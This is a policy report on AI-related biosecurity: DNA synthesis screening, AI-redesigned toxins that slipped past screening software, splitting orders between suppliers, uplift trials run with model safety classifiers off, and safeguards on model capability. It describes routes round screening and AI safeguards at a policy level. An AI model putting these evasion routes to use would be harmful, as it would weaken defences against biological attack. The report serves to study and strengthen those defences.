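Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue for "bounded autonomy" because AI systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty cope badly with cascading failures and other crises outside their training assumptions. Under bounded autonomy, a waterworks might let its AI system run a pump at between 40% and 80% of full power and change that level by at most five percentage points every ten minutes. A simple conventional controller would enforce these limits, and an operator would have to approve anything beyond them.

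Such limits reduce the size and speed of the first harm and give staff time to notice it. They make routine operation somewhat less efficient, because the cheapest setting will sometimes be outside the permitted range. They can also do harm in an emergency, if the right response is full power at once and the operator is slow to approve it. Limits at each site also do not control what all the sites do together. If a thousand factories use the same model to decide when to draw power, they may all switch on in the same minute even though each stays within its limits.

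### Drills and recovery

A fallback that nobody has practised may not work. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers, and that the risk of medical error is higher when they have to. In a useful drill, operators would switch the AI off for a few hours and measure how long staff take to regain full control. They could also discover hidden dependencies, such as an emergency phone list stored on the system that is down. The plant runs less efficiently during the drill, and the drill itself could cause an outage. Starting on a quiet night reduces that danger but makes the drill less like a real crisis.

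Drills at a single plant won't reveal how failures spread between companies. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping and stress-testing the infrastructure behind AI so that one broken component doesn't bring down the rest. The people who run the services need to take part in this work. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has a project on functions that keep people alive, expects that good solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity.

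Recovery plans limit the damage that continues after the original fault is fixed. Going back to an older version of a model doesn't refill a reservoir that the newer version emptied, and Delta was still cancelling flights days after CrowdStrike had withdrawn its update. A plan should therefore cover which services to restore first and how to correct decisions the AI system has already made. Staff also need disk encryption keys and a working older version of the software somewhere they can reach during an outage. Keeping the plan, keys and software current takes staff time and some spare equipment, but costs much less than a second workforce.

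Outside responders need to know where to go. Tully and colleagues knew of no organisation that could see in near-real time which US hospitals had lost their systems, and they suggest that measurements like theirs could provide this information. For the grid, the order of repair matters most. If a power cut stops the data centre that runs the grid operator's AI, the operator has to restore at least some of the power without that AI.

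## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Malicious software can do damage as soon as someone runs it, but a computer file that describes a virus can't infect anyone until somebody turns the design into physical material. A common way to do that is to order DNA from a supplier. The customer sends a sequence written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, or *nucleotides*, and the supplier builds the matching molecule and ships it. Laboratories rely on such orders to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. *Synthesis screening* means checking the orders, and the people who place them, for signs of danger.

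### Why check the order

Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that generative AI now touches nearly every step of developing a biological weapon, from the first idea to dispersal. But an AI-generated design stays digital until someone synthesises it, so many researchers still regard synthesis as the best place to intercept misuse. More than a billion people use AI, while far fewer companies make DNA to order, and those companies already know what each customer wants and where to send it.

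Suppliers began screening orders long before AI was a concern. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that researchers built poliovirus from synthetic genetic material in 2002 and that private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. Suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

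In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, screening is mainly a defence, because it acts after someone has used an AI model to plan or design something harmful but before the initial harm, here the first infection or poisoning. It can also work as avoidance if the prospect of being reported to the police deters people from trying.

### From order to decision

Screening software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material. If either check raises a doubt, a specialist reviews the order and can approve it, ask for more information, refuse it or refer it to the authorities. In *Closing the implementation gap*, Peresson and Stadler (2026) want the EU to standardise these four responses. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid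 Providers*, suppliers should refuse and report suspicious orders, but governments rather than suppliers should investigate whether a criminal is behind them.

The customer check matters because a correct match often has an innocent explanation. For example, a vaccine developer may need DNA from the pathogen the vaccine targets. Software that reads only the sequence can't distinguish this routine order from an identical one that is alarming because of who placed it.

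Malicious orders are also extremely rare, which makes human review expensive. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which ten come from people planning harm (all numbers here are invented). The software flags nine of those ten and 1% of the legitimate orders, so only about one in 1,100 of its roughly 10,000 flags is a real threat. If a specialist spends an hour reviewing each flag, at $100 an hour, the reviews cost about $1 million a year, or about $111,000 for each malicious order flagged.

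A more sensitive setting might flag all ten malicious orders but also 5% of the legitimate ones. The specialists would then have 50,000 orders to review, and catching the tenth malicious order would cost an extra $4 million. That may be worth the money if the order would have led to an epidemic. But the extra flags could also make the reviews worse, because a reviewer who has just cleared a thousand harmless orders may well clear the next one too quickly.

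Most flags are false alarms because so few orders are malicious. If 1,000 of the million orders were malicious, the original setting would flag 900 of them, and about one flag in twelve would be a real threat. Suppliers can't change how many orders are malicious, so they gain a lot from reducing false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would avoid nine reviews in ten without missing any more malicious orders.

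### Testing the software against AI-redesigned proteins

DNA carries instructions for making proteins, and many toxins are proteins. AI design tools can propose new versions of a protein that differ from the original in sequence but may still do the same thing. This is useful in medicine, but screening software that looks for resemblance to known hazards could miss a redesigned toxin.

For a workshop in October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and colleagues used AI to generate alternative versions of the toxin ricin. Nearly all passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, who was at the workshop, advised the researchers not to distribute their paper. They spent the next two years working with the makers of screening software before publishing a full study in *Science* in October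 2025.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools. Microsoft reported that the tools missed thousands of the variants. The software makers then updated their tools, which caught 97% of the designs judged most dangerous in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering trade publication.

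The researchers worked only with computer predictions and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. Some of those that got through may not work at all, so the first result looks somewhat less alarming, and the 97% is not a measured share of real toxins stopped. Probably the clearest lesson is that once the software makers knew about the weakness, they could fix most of it with an update, which is much easier than replacing equipment in every laboratory.

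Publishing the study in full would have given attackers a set of tested examples. The researchers therefore left the sensitive data and methods out of the paper and deposited them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that also offers free screening software. IBBIS reviews who is asking for the material and why, and gives access in tiers based on how sensitive the material is. Anthropic, facing a similar problem with unpatched software flaws, published only fingerprints of its reports, whereas IBBIS lets vetted outsiders examine the evidence itself.

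A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested whether four updated tools could recognise AI-redesigned proteins from short pieces of their sequence. Two did so reliably down to 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. Horvitz still says it is urgent to develop other approaches.

### Lists and functions

All of these tests started from proteins already known to be dangerous. One outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre on the 2025 study raised the harder problem of predicting whether a newly created protein will be dangerous.

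In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that the most significant structural weakness in current screening is its reliance on lists of regulated pathogens. They cite a Canadian team that reconstructed the infectious horsepox virus in 2017 using DNA from a company that screened orders against such lists. The report's chapter on prevention recommends function-based screening, which assesses what a sequence does instead of whether it resembles something on a list. FunGCAT, a US intelligence research programme, is developing tools to predict a sequence's function.

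Function-based screening is a sound research goal, but the report's proposal to make it compulsory for every supplier may be premature. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is still an unsolved problem, and a poor predictor would flag many harmless orders. Until the predictions improve, it seems safer to use them alongside the lists than to replace the lists.

Makers of AI design tools could help by marking their output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A supplier that found the mark would know something about where a design came from, but it could infer very little from the mark's absence, because natural proteins and the output of other tools don't carry it.

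### The law in December 2026

Suppliers in more than 50 countries must screen orders to comply with export controls, which restrict what they may ship abroad. Few countries require more than this, and *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that no binding global standard exists. How closely an order is checked can depend more on the supplier and the country than on what is ordered.

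| | Screening of domestic orders | Pending |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A condition of federal life-science funding, phased in until October 2027; otherwise mostly voluntary | Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty | Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | No bill in Mehta and Hopkins's survey |
| China | No national guidance; some major suppliers follow the IGSC protocol | No bill in Mehta and Hopkins's survey |

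The White House issued the current US policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline set by executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

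The previous framework, from 2024, also tied screening to funding but relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test and verify the screening services, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. This is an improvement if NIST can do the work. Its duties depend on available funding, and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts the money will arrive, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* news story.

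The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Someone planning an attack is also unlikely to be working on a federal grant, so the policy will help most if it leads suppliers to screen all their customers.

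The bills in Congress would extend screening to the private market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Suppliers would have to pass an assessment with audits, and civil penalties could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. But bills not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and NTI is already aiming for enactment early in the next one.

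The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, is broader than the US policy because it doesn't depend on funding. It would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk. The United Kingdom's guidance covers both orders and customers, but the country has no funding condition like the US one to enforce it. Mehta and Hopkins describe China as the largest market without national guidance, although major Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined the IGSC and attest that they screen.

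### Suppliers that don't screen

An attacker needs only one willing supplier, so the share of the market that screens orders matters more than the quality of the best screening. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for checks that its competitors skip. Membership of the IGSC is voluntary, and so far the new US policy changes this only for companies that want federally funded customers.

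US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and any foreign company that wants to sell to them would have to meet American screening rules, even if its own government doesn't require screening. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that this could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate looks too high for the present policy, which covers only part of the US market. Even if it were right, an attacker could still order from the suppliers that fill the other half.

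Partial coverage works much better if attackers can't tell which suppliers don't screen. If 80% of suppliers screen, an attacker who picks one at random has an 80% chance of being checked, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid every check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) therefore combines two goals for 2030 at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and policies and disclosures should leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy is fragile, though, and makes it harder for the public to judge whether screening works. Rules requiring every supplier to screen would make it unnecessary.

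### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a compact machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it. If these machines become cheap and powerful, having few DNA suppliers will no longer help screening much.

To address this, the US policy will require new synthesisers bought by federally funded laboratories to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to 王's summary, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many machines are already in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or replace them. Peresson and Stadler suggest updating older machines where possible, or having the institution check each job before it reaches the machine.

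There is still some time to add screening to benchtop DNA synthesis machines. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that most of those on the market fall outside US export controls, which cover only the most capable ones, but that the next generation is approaching that level. Building screening into new machines now is much easier than recalling them later, so early action in an adaptation buffer would clearly help here.

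### Orders spread between suppliers

Each supplier sees only its own orders. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, also quoted by 王, warns that someone could split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that no single order looks suspicious. Better recognition of short sequences helps detect such orders, and Horvitz's results on 50-nucleotide pieces are encouraging. However, short sequences are more likely to resemble something harmless, so screening them can add false alarms.

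Suppliers could also detect split orders by comparing orders with one another. S. 3741 would require them to support ways of doing this that protect customers' privacy, since a drug company won't want its competitors to learn what it is designing. This would only catch orders split among suppliers that take part. China has some of the largest suppliers, and mistrust between it and the United States makes sharing information about suspicious customers harder.

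### The cost to researchers

Screening mostly delays people who have done nothing wrong. A false alarm can hold up an experiment for days, and a small laboratory may have nobody to handle the paperwork. Esvelt expects the US policy to give biosafety officers an enormous amount of extra work. As DNA gets cheaper, screening will also make up a growing share of the price. Large suppliers can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, which could reduce competition.

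Some of these costs are avoidable. A supplier that has already verified a university department can approve its routine orders quickly, though verification protects less against someone inside the department. Small suppliers can buy screening from specialist companies or use free software. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest tax refunds or subsidies to cover the rest, which is reasonable because everyone benefits from preventing an epidemic.

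A ten-year cost-benefit analysis by RAND Europe, cited by Peresson and Stadler, estimates the benefit of mandatory screening in the EU at €4.6 billion a year, with about €6 of losses avoided for each euro spent. It estimates the benefit of voluntary measures at €193 million a year. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would stop, both of which have to be forecast. Still, the gap between the two estimates is a good argument against relying on voluntary measures.

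### What never reaches a DNA supplier

Screening can't catch someone who obtains a pathogen from nature, steals it from a laboratory or modifies an organism they already have. Gronvall stresses that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. A government with a weapons programme can make its own DNA. A trusted researcher can misuse DNA from a legitimate order or have an accident with it.

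The Belfer report's chapter on prevention proposes controls before and after the order that would cover some of these gaps. The controls before the order include safety tests for powerful AI models and restricted access to the most dangerous biological data. The chapter describes a five-tier scheme in which most data stay open and the most sensitive never leave a secure system where approved users can analyse them. It also proposes rules for releasing the weights of biological AI models. The developers of one such model, Evo 1, left dangerous data out of its training, but that protection is weak when users can download the weights and train the model further.

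After ordering DNA, someone still has to do the laboratory work, which takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a text. *Cloud labs* reduce the need for this skill because customers can design an experiment on a computer and have an automated laboratory carry it out. No uniform rules require these labs to check their customers or the requested experiments, and US biosafety requirements apply to them only if they receive federal funding. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would extend those requirements to all commercial cloud labs in the country. International standards would have to cover foreign labs, which American customers can use just as easily.

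## How much biological safeguards help: a forecasting study and a laboratory trial

Nobody can count the epidemics that DNA screening has prevented, so researchers estimate the value of biological safeguards indirectly. Some ask experts to forecast the risk with and without the safeguards. Others run uplift trials, which compare how well people do tasks with and without AI.

### Forecasts with and without safeguards

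*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest forecasting study. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, who gave similar answers.

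The experts first estimated the risk with no special assumptions, then estimated it again for scenarios in which AI had gained particular abilities. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In another, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus.

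| Assumption | Experts' median risk per year | Equivalent to one epidemic every |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 330 years |
| AI matches the top virology team on the test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same influenza capability, with safeguards | 0.4% | 250 years |

The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, because both assume the influenza capability, while the 1.5% comes from a different scenario. Going by these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the safeguards would save an average of 850 lives a year.

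The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* considers two sets of safeguards. In the first, AI companies keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks. Under the second, major economies legally require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Together, they also brought the forecast risk close to the baseline when the experts assumed that AI had enabled only a tenth of non-experts to make the virus.

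We can use these estimates to calculate how long the cumulative risk would take to reach a given level, although they don't locate a catastrophe threshold. At a constant 1.25% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic passes 10% after a little over eight years. At 0.4% a year, that takes 26 years. The real gain in time would probably be smaller, because the risk would not stay constant as AI kept improving.

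The 0.4% estimate also reflects more than resilience. Only the screening is adaptation, while private weights and protection against jailbreaks are capability-modifying interventions. Neither kind of measure exists yet in the form the experts assumed. Companies keep releasing open-weight models, and screening of domestic orders is still largely voluntary.

One of the assumed capabilities was matching the top virology team on a test, which most participants expected AI to do only after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts then imply a risk of 1.5% for 2028. That reading is probably too literal, because participants who expected this score in the 2030s may have imagined an AI system that was also good at many other things. The influenza scenario also depends on what people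 can actually do in a laboratory, which a test score can't show.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

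The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They got safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory methods or told them which materials to choose. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

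Three core tasks together served as a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

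AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they chose the analysis after seeing the results. The range of plausible values for the estimate (0.74 to 2.62) also includes no effect.

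The AI models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a beginner may not notice. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

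### What the null result rules out

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its estimate of AI's effect on the core tasks is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it.

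The researchers calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. An increase of that size would matter because the same number of attempts would produce nearly twice as many successes.

Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13% under the same conditions. That is far below the influenza scenario, in which half of non-experts succeed, but the trial's tasks and eight-week limit make the comparison loose.

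An attacker could find the work harder or easier than the trial's participants did. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants treat the tasks separately. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, do the work without these simplifications and join the steps together. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI, or specialised tools that make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences.

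An attacker might also have scientific training. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support weapons development. Trained biologists can ask better questions and catch more of a model's errors, so they may gain more from AI than the beginners in the trial did, though Hong and colleagues did not test this.

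### How well the forecasters did

The trial gave the Forecasting Research Institute a rare chance to check forecasts about biology and AI against a result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's outcome before it was published.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
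|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though 17 people are too few to prove much about virologists in general. Participants in the institute's two studies were wrong in opposite directions, expecting AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but to give beginners much more practical help than it did.

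Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance that an accident or attack would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, although o3 had already matched the virologists. This is another reason not to treat 1.5% as the current estimate.

Individual estimates varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The estimates were also much closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the result, and seeing other people's estimates can lead forecasters to converge even if they have learned nothing about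 epidemics.

Experience won't soon show which estimate is right. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 250 years without one to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Forecasters of rare catastrophes mostly don't get the feedback that lets forecasters of elections or football matches learn from their mistakes.

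The forecasts are still useful as a record of what informed people believe, and their belief that safeguards would help a lot agrees with the more direct arguments for screening. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and a funder can't learn from these numbers whether screening removes 90% of the added risk or 30%.

### The models of late 2026

Hong and colleagues tested models released by August 2025, and they warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Test scores have since risen far above those of human experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an average of 22% for experts. The trial is a good reason not to assume that such scores translate directly into laboratory skill, but it is not evidence that newer models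 are equally unhelpful.

Repeating the trial with current models would be much more informative than another written test. The institute's forecasters expected only modest change, with a median forecast that 7% of an AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

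Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident that any model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it applies the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This is compatible with the trial's result, because Anthropic relies mainly on written tasks and expert ratings, and a model can write an excellent plan that a beginner can't carry out.

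On a scale from 0 to 4, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 for uplift, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Reviewers found guessed quantities and errors of scale, which less expert users tended to carry forward.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again decided that the model did not cross CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of two exercises in which people used the model to plan difficult research. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors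 of judgement.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, agrees with the decision but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The scores rise a little with each model, and Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would trigger the higher threshold. Someone might also find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses after release. The unclear trigger seems easy to fix, since Anthropic already publishes a score it considers notable for some CB-1 tests, such as 0.80 on two long virology tasks, where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Similar scores for CB-2 tests would make a high result harder to explain away, although they wouldn't reveal abilities that the tests don't cover.

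The safeguards on a model involve the same compromise as DNA screening, whichever side of the line the model falls on. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless, but still barred risky fields such as virology and toxicology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar division for the newest version, in which everyone can use Fable with strong biology safeguards and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos. No one could control access to an open-weight model of the same ability in this way, and once people could download one, preventing an epidemic would depend much more on DNA suppliers.

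## Detecting and containing an engineered outbreak

DNA suppliers can do nothing more to stop an outbreak once people are infecting one another. The damage then depends on how soon someone notices the outbreak and how far people can cut transmission. Most of *Deterrence by Resilience*, the Belfer Center report whose prevention chapter covers DNA orders, is about this stage. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues discuss detection, attribution (working out where a pathogen came from), response and resilience. They use "resilience" to mean withstanding a biological incident and recovering from it as quickly and cheaply as possible.

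The title expresses a hope that nobody will bother to start an epidemic that is likely to die out. This is plausible for a government seeking a military advantage, but less so for a terrorist who would settle for a small outbreak and a lot of panic, and nobody can deter an accident. The same defences limit the damage in all these cases, so the argument for them doesn't depend much on deterrence.

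### Why many authors prefer general defences

Many biosecurity authors favour *pathogen-agnostic* defences, which work without anyone knowing the pathogen in advance. An air filter, for example, catches particles whatever virus they carry, whereas a test for influenza won't find a coronavirus. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect some engineered pathogens to be unfamiliar and hard to diagnose. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, add that AI tools for biology may improve at the pace of software, while physical defences grow much more slowly. Defenders can start work on general defences before a threat appears.

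In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), a virologist at Rutgers University, argues that defence should rest mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, supplemented by a few measures specific to AI. Kaelber rejects both the idea that AI will invent a civilisation-ending virus and the idea that it adds nothing to what experts can do. In Kaelber's view, AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but they can't invent a virus from scratch or replace the supplies needed to make one. Kaelber therefore expects the near-term danger to resemble that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes.

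Kaelber also doubts that slowing frontier models or strengthening their safeguards would limit biological threats the way it might limit cyberattacks, because the AI tools that matter most for designing viruses are not chatbots. The forecasters who expected safeguards on language models to help were thinking largely of novices, so both views could be right about different attackers.

The disagreement over general defences is smaller than it looks. Kaelber accepts that someone could alter a known virus to evade existing drugs, in which case a stockpile of those drugs would fail but respirators would still work. However, if most attacks would use relatives of known viruses, vaccine developers can do much of their work in advance, one viral family at a time.

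### What 27 days of warning requires

Suppose infections double every four days. A monitoring system that notices the outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught the disease, instead of one in 100, notices it when it is a hundredth of the size. The outbreak needs log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings to grow a hundredfold, so the earlier detection gains

6.6 × 4 ≈ 27 days.

In a city of a million people, the more sensitive test detects an outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000. The faster the infection spreads, the less time this gains defenders, and if infections double every two days, they gain 13 days. If the more sensitive test takes a week longer to give a result, they lose a week of that gain.

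Existing US systems are far from being able to detect an engineered outbreak early. Hospitals report unusual numbers of sick patients, but only after many people have fallen ill. A new disease can also be mistaken for a common one, as Covid-19 could be when it arrived during flu season with similar symptoms. BioWatch, a federal programme begun in 2003, has about 600 air samplers in more than 30 jurisdictions. It takes 12 to 36 hours to confirm a threat, tests only for known agents, and played no part in detecting Covid-19.

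Wastewater monitoring has done better. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite evidence that the Covid-19 virus appeared in sewage four to seven days before cases surged. If infections double every four days, the outbreak would be detected at between a half and under a third of its later size. This is useful, but if doctors would have noticed the outbreak at one infection in 100 people, sewage monitoring would have detected it at about one in 200 to one in 340, still far from one in 10,000.

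### Sequencing sewage and swabs

Most wastewater monitoring uses PCR, a method that copies and detects a chosen genetic sequence. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares it to searching a document for one word. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software then checks them for anything suspicious, including sequences nobody thought to search for.

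The best evidence that this can work at scale comes from CASPER, a US network that includes SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* reports on 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. The results followed the trends in PCR and clinical data for Covid-19, influenza and RSV, a common respiratory virus. They also showed the rise and fall of different variants. The study shows that the method can track epidemics of known viruses, but not how early it would detect a new one.

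Sewage contains very little material from human viruses, which makes a new one hard to detect. In one study, viruses made up less than 0.6% of the sequences even after researchers had removed solids and bacteria, according to *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, and most of those viruses infect bacteria or plants. Suppose that when 1% of a city is infected, one sequence in ten million comes from the new virus (an invented figure). A CASPER sample has about a billion sequences, so around 100 would come from the virus. If only one person in 10,000 were infected, the expected number would be one, which an analyst could easily miss or dismiss as an error. Getting back to 100 would take a hundred times as much sequencing. The cost of early warning therefore depends heavily on the real share, so Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated it for 11 human viruses in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater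 metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by combining four sequencing studies with infection data.

Nasal swabs avoid most of the bacteria in sewage but cover far fewer people. In November 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025), now called SecureBio Detection, was collecting 400 to 800 swabs a week. If one in 1,000 people in a city had the virus, 800 random swabs would have a 55% chance of detecting it, assuming the test never missed an infection. At one in 10,000 the chance would be only 8%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 swabs. Sampling travellers may help, since they can bring in a new pathogen early. But McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, cautions that how much other microbes obscure the virus can affect detection more than who is sampled.

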